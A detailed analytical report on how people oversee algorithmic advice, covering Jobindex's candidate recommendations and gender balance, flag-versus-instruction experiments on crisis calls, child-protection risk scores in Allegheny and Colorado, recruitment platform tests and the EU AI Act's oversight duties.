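Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal, hides candidates' names, photographs, birth dates and gender in its search results. It also gives its recruiters a list of recommended candidates that they can use or skip. In *Human, Algorithm, or Both?*, Kaya and Bogers compare the system's recommendations with the people recruiters contacted for 58,765 real vacancies.

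The recruiters contacted a more even mix of men and women than the system recommended. The mix was most even when they looked at the system's list and then searched for candidates themselves. But the vacancies where they used the list were of different kinds from those where they skipped it, which could explain most of the list's apparent benefit.

### How the recruiters work

Companies pay Jobindex to find people for their vacancies. When a recruiter opens a vacancy, the first screen shows 100 recommended candidates from a database of more than 180,000 résumés. The system picks them by calculating a matching score between the text of the job advertisement and the text of each résumé.

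The recruiter can go through this list or start searching straight away, using keywords, job titles and filters such as education and salary expectations. The search engine doesn't use AI. She then contacts the people she has picked, usually 15 to 25, and encourages them to apply. Unlike the payroll recruiter, she can easily reach people the system left out.

The data run from April 2023 to July 2025 and include about 1.35 million contacts. For an average vacancy, recruiters saw short summaries of 106 candidates, opened 24 résumés and contacted 23 people. They used the list for 37,070 vacancies (63%) and skipped it for the other 21,695.

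### Selection rates among qualified candidates

The study's measure is the selection-rate ratio of women to men, counting only qualified candidates:

share of qualified women selected ÷ share of qualified men selected

A ratio below 1 means women are under-represented, and a ratio above 1 means men are. Kaya and Bogers (2025) explain in *Mapping Stakeholder Needs to Multi-Sided Fairness in Candidate Recommendation for Algorithmic Hiring* that the researchers chose this measure after interviewing 40 recruiters, job seekers, company representatives and other Jobindex staff. Most interviewees wanted candidates to be qualified above all, and many also thought a list should reflect the mix of people among qualified candidates.

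One interviewee imagined 25 qualified candidates, five of them women. If a recruiter contacts one woman and four men, she has selected 1/5 of the women and 4/20 of the men. Both rates are 20%, so their ratio is 1.00, even though most of the people she contacted are men.

However, the study's main results count everyone with an online résumé as qualified. If the 25 candidates belong to a database of 500 women and 500 men, the rates become 1/500 and 4/500, and the ratio for the same choice falls to 0.25. A low ratio in the main results could therefore reflect discrimination or just the occupations that men and women work in, so the results measure gender balance better than fairness.

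### What the study measured

The table shows the average ratio at each stage. The last column converts it into a rough estimate of the number of women among 23 people contacted, based on the mix of men and women in the database. If men and women were selected at equal rates, about 11 of the 23 would be women.

| Who chose | Summaries seen | Résumés opened | People contacted | Women per 23 contacted |
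|---|---|---|---|---|
| System alone | – | – | 0.699 | 9.0 |
| Recruiters who skipped the list | 0.687 | 0.693 | 0.813 | 9.8 |
| Recruiters choosing from the list | 0.650 | 0.743 | 0.791 | 9.6 |
| The same recruiters searching afterwards | 0.754 | 0.792 | 0.876 | 10.2 |
| List and later searches combined | 0.734 | 0.783 | 0.854 | 10.1 |

The figure for the system alone is hypothetical. It shows what would have happened if, for each vacancy, Jobindex had automatically contacted as many top-ranked candidates as the recruiters contacted.

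The combined process scored 0.041 higher than searching alone, or about one extra woman for every three or four vacancies. The paper gives this gap as 0.063, but that is the difference between searching alone and the later searches. Both processes score just above the usual warning threshold of 0.80, which the researchers use only as an illustration because it comes from American guidance.

Kaya and Bogers suggest that the system learned its imbalance from recruiters' past choices. Jobindex trained it on replies from people recruiters had contacted, so it had no replies from anyone they had passed over. Until September 2021, recruiters could see names and photographs in the search results.

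They also conclude that closer attention makes recruiters' choices fairer, because the ratio rises between the summaries seen and the people contacted. This pattern could arise without any such effect, because the researchers pooled all the vacancies in each month. Suppose a recruiter fills two vacancies and ignores gender in both:

| Vacancy | Summaries seen | Women among them | People contacted | Women among them |
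|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electrician | 200 | 20 | 20 | 2 |
| Nurse | 50 | 45 | 20 | 18 |
| Total | 250 | 65 (26%) | 40 | 20 (50%) |

Women's share nearly doubles only because the recruiter looked through more candidates to find electricians. The study doesn't report whether recruiters search longer in male-dominated fields, but analysing each vacancy separately would remove the problem.

### Whether seeing the list made the difference

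Recruiters chose when to use the list, often based on the vacancy's industry and how difficult it looked. The comparison between using and skipping the list is therefore not a randomised experiment.

The system's own recommendations offer a way to check whether the vacancies differed. The system produced a list for every vacancy before the recruiter decided whether to use it, so her decision could not have affected what was on it. Yet the top candidates had a ratio of 0.710 in the vacancies where recruiters used the list, compared with 0.699 across all vacancies. The ratio for skipped vacancies, x, follows approximately from:

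0.699 × 58,765 = 0.710 × 37,070 + x × 21,695

This gives x ≈ 0.68.

| | List used | List skipped |
|---|---|---|
| System's top candidates | 0.710 | about 0.68 |
| People whom recruiters contacted | 0.854 | 0.813 |
| Difference | 0.14 | about 0.13 |

So recruiters improved on the system's gender balance by nearly the same amount whether or not they looked at its recommendations. About three-quarters of the 0.041 advantage was already present in the system's lists. If the calculation uses all 100 recommended candidates instead of the top ones, the whole advantage was already there. Kaya and Bogers don't make this comparison, and averaging ratios is imprecise, but the result leaves little evidence that the list itself improved recruiters' choices.

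The evidence that recruiters chose a more balanced group than the system did is much stronger, because that comparison uses the same vacancies and the same number of people for each.

The high ratio for later searches is also easy to misread. Suppose a recruiter using only search would contact 10 women and 13 men. With recommendations, she finds two of those women and four of those men on the recommended list, contacts them, and finds the other eight women and nine men by searching. Her later search looks more balanced than searching alone would have, but she has contacted the same people. The total for both steps is therefore the better figure to compare.

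Gender balance in the combined process also improved over the 27 months. Kaya and Bogers suggest this happened because recruiters learned the list's strengths and weaknesses. But the system's recommendations for these vacancies also became more balanced, even though Jobindex never retrained it, so changes in the database or the vacancies probably explain at least part of the trend.

### Missing gender data and different occupations

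Jobindex stopped asking new users for their gender in September 2021, so the researchers inferred many people's gender from their first names. In a test on people who had reported their gender, the method was almost always right when it assigned one. About 41% of the résumés had a self-reported gender and 36% an inferred one. The trends were the same when the researchers used only self-reported gender, so wrong guesses are unlikely to have produced the main results.

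The remaining 23% had no known gender. People with names rare in Denmark are probably over-represented among them, because the method can't classify names that aren't in its data. The results may therefore describe immigrants less well.

Occupation matters more. The researchers also calculated the ratio within each of 87 job categories, counting only the résumés in that category as qualified. These are some of the results for categories that men or women dominate:

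| Job category | Larger group among résumés | Ratio, women to men |
|---|---|---|
| Medical secretary | 88% women | 2.43 |
| Nurse and midwife | 71% women | 0.87 |
| Childcare | 64% women | 0.73 |
| Electrician | 81% men | 0.59 |
| Telecommunications and data communication | 76% men | 0.37 |
| Executive management | 75% men | 1.39 |

Women were over-represented among the people contacted in only 13 of the 87 categories, so occupational differences don't explain all of the imbalance. But the categories are too broad to show whether, for example, the women electricians in the database had the certificates or experience that a particular vacancy required. Kaya and Bogers point out that requirements can also make the measure reflect past inequality, if women had fewer chances to gain the experience employers ask for.

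The researchers suggest that recruiters may try to compensate for an occupation's gender imbalance. That would fit childcare, where recruiters contacted a larger share of the men than of the women. But they also contacted a larger share of the men in nine of the ten most male-dominated categories, where compensating would mean favoring women.

The study doesn't break these results down by whether recruiters used the list. Doing so would be fairly simple and would improve the comparison without a new experiment. Outsiders can't do it, because only Kaya, who works at Jobindex, had access to the data.

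### What happened after the first contact

Jobindex usually doesn't learn whom its clients hire, only how candidates respond to a recruiter's message. About 15% responded positively, 14% negatively, and 71% did not respond.

More balanced groups had very slightly higher rates of positive responses from candidates (a correlation of 0.067). This is mildly reassuring, because recruiters who contacted unsuitable people for the sake of balance might have received fewer positive responses. But a candidate's interest in a job doesn't show that the employer would consider them suitable.

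Bias can also enter later. In the earlier interviews by Kaya and Bogers, Jobindex staff who dealt with clients said that some companies did not want women who had small children or might soon take maternity leave. Such a company could receive a balanced set of applications and still hire only men.

### How recruiters could affect a balance they can't see

Kaya and Bogers suggest that recruiters may be aiming for diversity, consciously or not. That is difficult without knowing candidates' gender, but the masking may be incomplete. The study describes masking only in the search result summaries, not in the full résumés that recruiters can open.

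Candidates can also reveal their gender themselves. Jobindex's *The path to the best candidates*, an older guide for employers, shows sample search results from before the masking in which some people state their gender in their headlines. A résumé in the database can also include attached documents and links to social media, according to Jobindex's privacy information.

Recruiters could also change the gender balance without knowing anyone's gender. A recruiter who searches for an additional job title will contact more women if women use that title more often. Filters can have a similar effect. Jobindex's *Unlock the full potential of the CV Database* warns employers that filters exclude everyone who left the relevant field blank. If women in an occupation were less likely to state their management experience, a filter for it would exclude a larger share of women than men.

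The list could also help recruiters search, because a recruiter who reads several recommended résumés may notice unfamiliar job titles and use them in her next search. In the interviews, staff described a new recruiter who did not know which keywords to use and so could have missed relevant people. The study didn't test whether the list led to better keywords, but Jobindex records recruiters' searches and could check.

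Recruiters' individual preferences seem less important. Differences between recruiters accounted for only 2.7% of the variation in the ratio, so there is no sign that a few strongly biased people caused the imbalance. However, this figure would not reveal a bias that all the recruiters shared, and a ratio based on about 23 contacts varies a good deal by chance.

Masking keeps recruiters from seeing that a list is skewed, though they may not think to check anyway. When the researchers described a list with only men near the top, none of the recruiters they interviewed considered whether they could spot such a problem themselves.

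### A trial that could separate the design features

Three features of Jobindex's design could plausibly matter. Recruiters are free to ignore the list, they can easily search beyond it, and they don't see candidates' identities in the results. Jobindex could test the first two by randomly assigning vacancies within each job category to different versions of the screen:

| Version | What the recruiter does | What the comparison would test |
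|---|---|---|
| Search only | Never sees a recommended list | The starting point for the other versions |
| Optional list | Uses or skips the list, as now | The overall effect of offering recommendations |
| Required list | Reviews the list, then searches | Whether seeing the list changes later searches |
| List only | Chooses from the list and cannot search | How much the further search contributes |
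| List last | Searches first, then reviews the list | Whether the order matters, as it did in some laboratory studies |

The time allowed for each vacancy would have to be the same in every version, since recruiters who review a list and then search may otherwise just work longer. The researchers should count every vacancy in the version it was assigned to, even if the recruiter ignored an optional list. The "list only" version might also serve clients and candidates badly, so it would be better to try it on past vacancies.

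Hiding candidates' identities needs a separate test because anonymity had mixed effects in the studies described earlier. Showing real candidates' names and photographs again could expose them to discrimination, so a safer trial would compare the present screen with one that also hides names, attachments and gendered wording in the full résumé until the recruiter has chosen whom to contact.

The effects would probably be small, because women's share of contacts differs by only 1.2 percentage points between when recruiters use the list and when they skip it. If that share typically varies by 25 points between vacancies, which is an assumption, a trial would need about 7,000 vacancies per version to have an 80% chance of detecting a gap of that size. Jobindex handled about 2,200 of the analysed vacancies a month, so comparing two versions would take a little over six months. The trial could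 be smaller if the researchers adjusted for the gender balance of the system's list, which they could record for every vacancy even when the recruiter never saw the list.

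## Screening emergency and child-protection calls

A list of "recommended candidates", like the one on Jobindex, advises a recruiter on whom to contact. Software could instead state a fact about each person, such as a missing certificate, and leave the decision to the recruiter. *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making* (Adam, Balagopalan and colleagues, 2022) tested this difference with 954 people, who chose between sending medical help and calling the police for men in a mental-health crisis. Biased instructions made participants call the police more often for African-American and Muslim men. The same biased advice had no significant effect when it appeared as a flag that left the decision to them.

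Child-protection workers in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, have had a risk score on their screens since 2016. They overrode it fairly often, and more often when it was wrong. This is some of the most favourable evidence for human review of AI advice, probably in large part because the workers had information the model lacked.

### Medical help or the police

The participants were 438 clinicians from hospitals in the United States and Canada and 516 members of the public. Each read eight summaries of calls to a fictional crisis hotline, and every call was about a man. The researchers randomly varied whether a summary described the man as African-American or Caucasian, and whether it mentioned that he was Muslim. They told participants to call the police only if they believed the man might turn violent.

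A group of 210 people decided without advice. The others saw the output of a language model that was either unbiased or much more likely to suggest calling the police for African-American and Muslim men. The researchers created the biased version by retraining GPT-2, an early language model, on only about 2,000 short example sentences.

Some participants saw the model's output worded as an instruction, such as "our model thinks you should call for police help". Others saw it worded as a flag, "our model has flagged this call for risk of violence". This second group saw no flag on calls where the instruction would have been to send medical help.

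The table shows the odds of calling the police for an African-American man divided by the odds for a Caucasian man, and the same ratio for Muslim men relative to men whose religion the summary did not mention. A value of 1 means equal treatment, and an asterisk marks a statistically significant difference.

| | No advice | Unbiased instruction | Biased instruction | Unbiased flag | Biased flag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
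| Clinicians, African-American men | 0.84 | 0.72 | 1.54* | 0.99 | 1.12 |
| Clinicians, Muslim men | 0.85 | 0.98 | 1.49* | 1.01 | 0.79 |
| Public, African-American men | 1.10 | 0.89 | 1.55* | 1.14 | 1.02 |
| Public, Muslim men | 0.73 | 1.07 | 1.72* | 0.78 | 0.83 |

With an odds ratio of 1.54, clinicians who called the police for 30% of Caucasian men, for example, would call for about 40% of African-American men in the same situation. Clinical experience did not clearly reduce this disparity.

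Participants showed no significant bias without advice, but the summaries stated race and religion openly. Adam and colleagues acknowledge that a name, an accent or a photograph might have brought out biases that this wording did not.

They also analysed each group separately, which doesn't directly test whether instructions and flags differ. A rough direct comparison, calculated from the published confidence intervals, supports a difference between biased instructions and biased flags for Muslim men (p ≈ 0.03 for clinicians and 0.003 for the public). The evidence is much weaker for African-American men (p ≈ 0.25 and 0.07), although the flag may well have helped in both cases.

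### Why the instruction had more influence

Adam and colleagues suggest that instructions encouraged people to accept the AI's advice blindly, while flags let them use their own judgement. An instruction states which option to choose, but someone who sees a flag still has to decide whether the summary describes a man who might turn violent, and may reread it to find out.

The experiment didn't test that explanation. Participants were supposed to call the police whenever they expected violence, so a flag for violence was close to an instruction to call.

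The formats also differed in how often people saw a message. Instructions appeared with every call, but no flag appeared when the model favoured medical help, and a missing flag is easy to overlook. Testing a version that displayed "no risk of violence found" on those calls would show how much of the effect came from the wording.

The result for instructions agrees with Wilson and colleagues' findings on biased green checks. The result for flags has less support, because the plus and minus grades in the European Commission's experiment were also descriptive but still shifted choices towards men. None of the hiring experiments described earlier varied only the wording, so a replication with résumés would be valuable.

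### What a flag loses when the advice is good

If people give a flag less weight, they may also ignore it when it is right. The next table shows how much the odds of calling the police rose when the model suggested it.

| | Unbiased instruction | Biased instruction | Unbiased flag | Biased flag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians | 2.74* | 2.82* | 1.57* | 0.87 |
| Public | 2.87* | 3.82* | 1.18 | 0.99 |

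Suppose again that clinicians would call the police 30% of the time when the model did not suggest it. An unbiased instruction would raise that to 54%, but an unbiased flag would raise it only to 40%. Among the public, neither biased nor unbiased flags had a detectable influence. So if the unbiased model's advice was sound, presenting it as a flag lost some of its benefit. Adam and colleagues measured whether people agreed with the model, not whether they made the right decision.

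Clinicians seem to have followed the unbiased flags and ignored the biased ones, as a designer would hope. The difference between these two responses is of borderline statistical significance (p ≈ 0.05 by the same rough method). The researchers mention that clinicians may have ignored the biased model because it suggested calling the police more often overall, which they may have found unreasonable. If so, they reacted to the number of flags rather than the bias, and might not have noticed the bias in a model that flagged more Muslim men and correspondingly fewer others.

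### Flags on a résumé screen

For an applicant without a recognised payroll certificate, the software could use any of these messages:

| Message | What the recruiter still has to decide |
|---|---|
| "Do not invite" | Whether to obey |
| "Low match" | Whether the system is right about the applicant overall |
| "No payroll certificate found" | Whether the applicant has one under another name, and whether the job needs it |

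The last message is closest to a useful flag because it gives the recruiter something specific to check. Adam and colleagues consider risk scores similar to flags, since a score doesn't specify an action. But a matching score on a sorted shortlist works more like an instruction, because the recruiter's task is to pick good matches and the list already ranks them.

*Owning Decisions*, a philosophical paper on AI advice, argues that descriptive systems can favour certain goals even though they leave the final value judgement to a person. For example, flagging every career gap implies to recruiters that gaps matter, even if nobody at the company decided they should.

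### How the Allegheny score works

Allegheny County's child-maltreatment hotline receives about 15,000 calls a year, according to *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (2021). A call screener decides whether to send someone to investigate. The law requires an investigation for some allegations, including sexual abuse. For the rest, the screener considers what the caller said and can look up the family's records, which include earlier child-welfare cases, criminal history and use of public services. The records contain hundreds of items, too many to review systematically for every call.

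The county introduced the Allegheny Family Screening Tool in August 2016 to condense these records into one number. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) explains the calculation. One model estimates the probability that the authorities will place a child outside the home, and another estimates the probability of a further call about the child. The software converts each probability into a score from 1 to 20, with each score covering a twentieth of cases. The screener sees the highest score from either model for any child in the call.

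Suppose a call concerns two children:

| | Placement score | Further-call score |
|---|---|---|
| Older child | 12 | 15 |
| Younger child | 18 | 9 |

The screen shows 18 and labels the case a "mandatory screen-in" because a placement score has reached that level. The screener can still decline to investigate if a supervisor approves. If the 18 had come from the further-call model, the screener would have seen the same number without the label.

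The display therefore describes the risk in most cases and comes close to an instruction in the most serious ones. It gives no reasons for the score.

### The fault that displayed wrong scores

After the launch, the county discovered that some database queries had wrongly returned zeros, so screeners had seen incorrect scores. Most were close to the correct score, but some were far off. The mistake gave De-Arteaga and colleagues an unusual chance to see how professionals respond to real errors, since deliberately introducing errors into child-protection cases would be unethical. They recalculated the correct scores and studied 11,802 calls from before and after the launch.

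Screeners did use the tool. They investigated about 45% of cases both before and after the launch, but among cases whose correct score made investigation mandatory, the share they investigated rose from 58% to 71%.

Screeners and their supervisors investigated 66% of all the cases that the screen labelled mandatory, and 57% of those it labelled mandatory only because of the fault. They were therefore more likely to reject a wrong label. The difference is real but modest, and more than half of the wrong labels still ended in an investigation, though some of those families would have been investigated anyway.

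Screeners were better at catching scores that were too low. When the displayed score was between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of cases whose correct score was higher and about 30% of the others. Investigators then opened a case for more than half of the families in the first group and 15% in the second. Screeners investigated cases that should have been labeled mandatory about as often as those labeled correctly, even when the displayed placement score was more than 12 points too low.

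The screeners could do this without noticing the fault, because they had heard the call and could open the original records, which still contained the correct information. De-Arteaga and colleagues also point out that these screeners had learned the job before the tool existed.

Experience of making decisions without a score may be hard to replace. *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making* (2022), a study of child-abuse hotline screening, found that less experienced workers followed the score more closely than senior workers who had made such decisions before the tool was introduced. A recruiter who has always had a matching score might likewise be less able to judge candidates without it.

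The correct score is the one the model should have displayed, and it can still be wrong about a child. The recalculation also used information that had changed since the call, such as who the suspected perpetrator was. If that information came from an investigation, some scores may have risen because a screener chose to investigate. De-Arteaga and colleagues expect such changes to have affected the scores less than the zeros did.

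### Racial gaps for the tool alone and with workers

Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues (2022) asked what would have happened if Allegheny County had investigated every case that the tool rated high-risk, and no others. The county later told them that their data contained errors, including several identity numbers for the same child. *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities"* (Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues, 2022) repeats the calculations with corrected data.

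| | Black children investigated | White children investigated | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers before the tool | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 points |
| Workers with the tool | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 points |
| Tool alone | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 points |

Cheng and colleagues conclude that workers reduced the tool's racial disparities. The workers' decisions did show a smaller racial gap than the tool alone would have produced, so they seem to have prevented a wider one. But the tool did little to narrow the workers' own gap, which barely changed after they started using it.

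The tool alone would also have investigated more children overall, which could inflate its gap. Under a stricter rule, with only the mandatory cases investigated, the county would have reached 32.5% of Black children and 20.8% of white children by the published figures, a gap of 11.7 points. The tool's gap is larger than the workers' under either rule, so the number of investigations can't explain the difference.

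A smaller gap is not necessarily fairer. An investigation can protect a child, but it can also be a frightening intrusion on a family that has done nothing wrong. Whether 7 points is too much or too little depends on how many children in each group were in danger, which these figures don't measure.

The corrected data reversed another result. In the original analysis, the tool alone was accurate for 51.0% of children, and workers using the tool were accurate for 46.5%. The corrected figures are 48.4% and 50.4%, and Stapleton and colleagues no longer conclude that either is more accurate. Accuracy is also hard to define here, because an investigation can lead to a child's removal, which is the outcome the model predicts.

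### What the workers knew

Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues interviewed Allegheny workers and observed them on the job for *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare* (2022). Workers relied less on the score when they knew something relevant that the model had not captured. For instance, one worker considered a ten-year-old prison record irrelevant to a family's present situation, according to the research team's summary, *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (GroupLens, 2022).

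The workers and the model also assessed different things. *Towards a Learner-Centered Explainable AI* (2022), a follow-up by the same team, explains that workers focused on a child's immediate safety, whereas the model predicted indirect signs of risk over a much longer period. When they disagreed, therefore, neither was necessarily wrong.

But Kawakami and colleagues found that organisational pressures and workers' beliefs about the tool's abilities also influenced how much they relied on it. Workers can also appeal to context to justify a decision they have already made. *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Wildeman, 2026) used verbatim transcripts of caseworkers' discussions. The caseworkers paid attention only to very high or very low scores. When they disagreed with a score, they said the algorithm gave too much weight to the past and lacked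 context, and they seldom changed their decisions to match the score. The transcripts don't show whether children were safer as a result.

### A randomised trial in Colorado

Grimon and Mills (2025), in *Better Together?*, compared what happened to children who were randomly assigned, by household, to have a risk score available or not. The trial randomized 4,681 children between November 2020 and March 2022 in a large Colorado county, where teams of about five workers discuss each call the next weekday morning.

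The score again ran from 1 to 20, and predicted whether the agency would remove the child from home within two years. It was based mainly on the family's history with the agency and did not take the current allegation into account. The supervisor usually looked up the score after the team had heard the full call report. Workers knew what kind of information the score used, and their training included examples of when not to follow it. For example, a child with no history could have a low score but a clear allegation of sexual abuse, which the law required workers to investigate. The tool had no mandatory label and its use was voluntary, but teams wrote down the score in at least 73% of the cases where it was available.

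| Outcome with the score available | Change | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Combined index of hospital visits linked to maltreatment | −0.05 standard deviations | 0.046 |
| Hospital admissions involving an injury | −21% | 0.068 |
| Children in the worst 1% of the index | −60%, or about 20 fewer children | 0.004 |

These results are encouraging but not conclusive. The researchers chose the six hospital measures in the index in advance, but not how to combine them, and the p-value rose to 0.10 when they counted distinct visits instead. They also hadn't planned the analysis of the worst 1%.

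More surprisingly, workers didn't investigate more children, either overall or among those with high scores. They chose different children, in ways the score alone doesn't explain. Among the children they investigated, the share found to have injuries rose by five percentage points, from 6%.

Grimon and Mills think the score saved workers from having to piece together a family's history, which freed them to consider what had changed. When the score was available, discussion notes were about four percentage points more likely to mention siblings or custody (p = 0.059) and to use words relating to time, such as "prior" or "new" (p = 0.039). The benefits came mostly in complicated cases, such as those where the notes expressed uncertainty. However, the researchers can't rule out that seeing any number would have reminded workers to consider the family's history.

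Without the score, workers investigated Black children with below-median risk 60 percentage points more often than other children at that risk level, but with the score they investigated both groups at similar rates. The trial's findings on race are tentative because only 170 of the children were Black, and some of the groups in this comparison contained as few as 23 Black children.

The county couldn't legally let the algorithm decide alone, so Grimon and Mills estimated what would have happened if it had. They write in the abstract that workers with the tool would outperform the algorithm alone. Their best estimate favours the workers on child harm, even with assumptions that help the algorithm, but the difference is not statistically significant under realistic conditions. There is stronger evidence that letting the algorithm decide would have led to investigations of significantly more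 Hispanic and low-income children than workers investigated on their own.

### Why these workers did better than most participants in hiring experiments

The most important difference is probably that workers had relevant evidence from the call that the score could not reflect, because neither tool used the caller's account. Professionals in the European Commission's experiment had no evidence beyond what the discriminatory system used, and Wilson and colleagues had closely matched their qualified applicants.

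The workers also made decisions with colleagues. In Allegheny, a supervisor had to agree before a screener could dismiss the most serious cases, and in Colorado the whole team had to agree on every decision. The workers also had more at stake because their decisions affected real children.

The contrast comes partly from how researchers measured success. Hiring experiments often count how many wrong recommendations people accept. Allegheny's record is mixed by that standard, since screeners investigated 57% of the cases with a wrong mandatory label. The Colorado trial measured whether outcomes improved when workers had the tool, which can happen even if they miss many of its errors.

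A recruiter who has only the résumé usually has no such private evidence, because the software has read the same document, though she may know that a certificate has changed its name or that the manager now needs someone who can start immediately. An employer could give her more evidence by having her phone applicants or mark a short work sample before she sees the score. Grimon and Mills suggest that withholding some information from an algorithm may help, because people then know what they can contribute. Nobody tested this in the hiring experiments described earlier.

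Knowledge that the system lacks is useful only if it concerns the job. A recruiter might learn on the phone that an applicant plays hockey, and a rule that rewards her for using "context" could let her present affinity bias as sound judgment.

### Criticism and current status

Critics object to the data these tools learn from. According to research cited in *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (2023), the child welfare system watches some families too closely and makes arbitrary decisions about them, and tools such as Allegheny's absorb these biases. A family that has used public services has more records for a model to count than one that paid for private help. The Allegheny model also predicts whether the authorities will remove a child, a decision that can itself be biased. Workers can correct for these biases only if they don't share them.

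Supporters point to the county's safeguards. *Soliciting Stakeholders' Fairness Notions in Child Maltreatment Predictive Systems* (2021) reports that the county had researchers carry out an ethical analysis before the launch and an independent evaluation afterwards. The county was also open about the faulty scores, which made De-Arteaga and colleagues' study possible.

Since 2022, a federal inquiry has been examining whether the tool discriminates against people with disabilities. *The Number That Knocks* (PMC Intelligence Desk, 2026), a newsletter critical of these tools, reported in July 2026 that the inquiry was still open and had produced no public findings, so it doesn't establish that the tool discriminates. The newsletter also reported that the federal government has offered $6 million for state and tribal agencies to pilot predictive tools, including tools for hotline calls.

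Los Angeles County had worse results. Its first pilot correctly identified 171 cases at the highest risk but raised 3,829 false alarms, or about 22 for each correct one, according to the second part of Project Milk Carton's *The Number that Knocks* (2026). At that rate, workers would mostly learn to ignore even a carefully worded flag. The county abandoned that system and later adopted a different one, after reporting that the new system had improved child safety.

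## What recruitment software shows its users and what the law requires

Unlike the child-protection workers, recruiters usually have only the résumé and what the software shows them about it. Recent tests and interviews suggest that some products do little to help recruiters spot wrong scores, and that some recruiters don't look for them.

Lawmakers nevertheless rely on people to catch such mistakes. From 2 December 2027, the European Union's AI Act will require that a trained person be able to understand and override hiring systems. New York City instead requires audits of the software. Neither law expressly requires employers to measure how many of the software's errors their recruiters catch.

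### Identical résumés with different scores

Privacy International's *Humanless Resources?* (2026) reports tests that the campaign group ran in January and February 2026 on two recruitment platforms, Manatal and Talenteria. Two of its employees acted as applicants, one for a legal post and one for a technology post. The group posted ten identical advertisements for each job. Each employee applied to all ten with the same CV, then sent it ten times to a single advertisement.

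Both platforms gave identical applications different scores. On Talenteria, the differences were large enough to decide whether an applicant was interviewed or rejected. Privacy International had chosen the cut-offs itself, telling the software to reject applicants who scored below 6 out of 10, interview those between 6 and 9, and put higher scorers in the offer pile (*Technical Annex*, 2026). Other cut-offs would have affected different applicants, but any cut-off can separate identical applications if their scores vary.

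Suppose an applicant's score varies around an average of 6.2 with a standard deviation of 0.5. If the scores follow a bell curve, a cut-off of 6 will reject that applicant about 34% of the time. Averaging four separate scores would reduce this to about 21%. The software could also show the recruiter the range of scores instead of a single number, so she could see that 6.2 and 5.9 mean much the same thing.

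The platforms also gave higher scores to CVs that ChatGPT had written from the job advertisement, even though these did not name the applicants' employers or universities. Neither platform explained much about how it turned a CV into a number, and both presented the algorithm's assessment as the default.

Talenteria also offered video interviews with a bot, which produced a recording, a transcript, a summary and a score. A recruiter who watched the recording and disagreed with the score could not change it. In its reply to the group, Talenteria (2026) wrote that recruiters can now override the match score, which rates the CV, but did not say whether they can also override the interview score.

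Talenteria also wrote that it now uses newer OpenAI models and derives more specific criteria from each job description. It releases a new version about once a month, so the current product may behave differently. It acknowledged that scores can vary but pointed out that qualified people also judge the same CV differently. A recruiter may still expect more consistency from a number than from a colleague's opinion.

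The tests used two people's CVs, two jobs and free trial accounts, and Manatal described its AI features as unfinished. The tests show that these faults can occur in products on sale, but not how common the faults are.

### Tools for building a hiring model

Some employers build their own models with automated machine-learning tools, which choose and adjust a model for people who are not data scientists. In his doctoral thesis, *Designing for Ethical AI*, Narayanan (2025) examined eight of these tools, four with a graphical interface and four that required users to write code. He ran them on public hiring datasets and, acting as a non-expert, worked through typical tasks such as finding a bias and producing an audit report.

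Only a few tools displayed alerts, explanations or prompts about fairness. Most did not let users meaningfully adjust or override the tool's fairness settings, and very few had a dashboard comparing results for different groups. Users therefore had to suspect a problem before they could find it. An analyst building the payroll model might see that it is 85% accurate and never learn that it rejects suitable women more often than suitable men.

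Narayanan simulated non-expert users instead of observing real ones, who might have found more or fewer of the features. He notes that some leading vendors, including two whose products he tested, have started to add bias detection. The thesis concerns the people who build a model, so it doesn't show what a recruiter would later see on a shortlist.

### Recruiters' sense of control

For *Resume-ing Control* (2026), Surati, Bellini and Black interviewed 22 recruiting professionals in the United States between September and December 2025. All had used generative AI, such as ChatGPT, in hiring. Most interviews lasted about an hour. Participants described their most recent hire in detail to help them remember what they had done.

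The recruiters overwhelmingly felt they controlled hiring decisions. Yet many used AI to write job descriptions, interview questions and scoring rubrics, or to summarise résumés and interviews. One recruiter "almost blindly" advanced the 15% of applicants an AI agent had approved. She still felt in control because she was responsible and the bot did what she told it. Another trusted her AI filter enough not to check which applicants it had removed.

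An override button on the shortlist comes too late to correct some of this influence. A recruitment director described an AI-written rubric with a seventh item that should not have been there. His team missed it, and it led to inappropriate rankings. If an AI system mistakenly added "experience of international payroll" to the requirements for a payroll job, the recruiter could check every résumé carefully and still apply the wrong standard.

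AI may also increase affinity bias indirectly. Many of the recruiters distrusted résumés that matched the advertisement too well, because they suspected AI had written them. Some relied instead on gut instinct and their sense of who would fit the company's culture, much like the evaluators in Rivera's study. The polished wording that earned applicants higher scores from Manatal and Talenteria could therefore make a recruiter suspicious.

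The interviews can't show how often any of this happens or whether AI changed who got a job. They relied on what 22 people remembered and were willing to admit. Surati and colleagues recruited 19 of them by contacting 560 people on LinkedIn and found the other three through personal contacts and referrals. Some participants were careful, including one who did not trust AI to screen applicants at all. But the study gives good reason not to treat a recruiter's feeling of control as evidence that she checks the software's work.

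### What the EU AI Act will require

The AI Act lists filtering job applications and evaluating candidates as high-risk uses of AI. It divides the duties between the provider, usually the vendor, and the deployer, usually the employer.

Article 13 requires the provider to supply instructions that explain the system's purpose, its accuracy and the known circumstances in which it may cause harm. For the payroll software, the instructions could include a warning that it tends to miss certificates issued under an old name. But the instructions go to the employer, and the recruiter may never see the warning unless someone puts it on her screen.

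Article 14 requires the provider to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people overseeing it must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it malfunctions
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse the output
- stop the system safely.

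Article 26 of the EU AI Act requires employers to assign human oversight of the software to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. A junior recruiter who needs a manager's permission to invite any candidate the software scores below 70 would probably not have enough authority.

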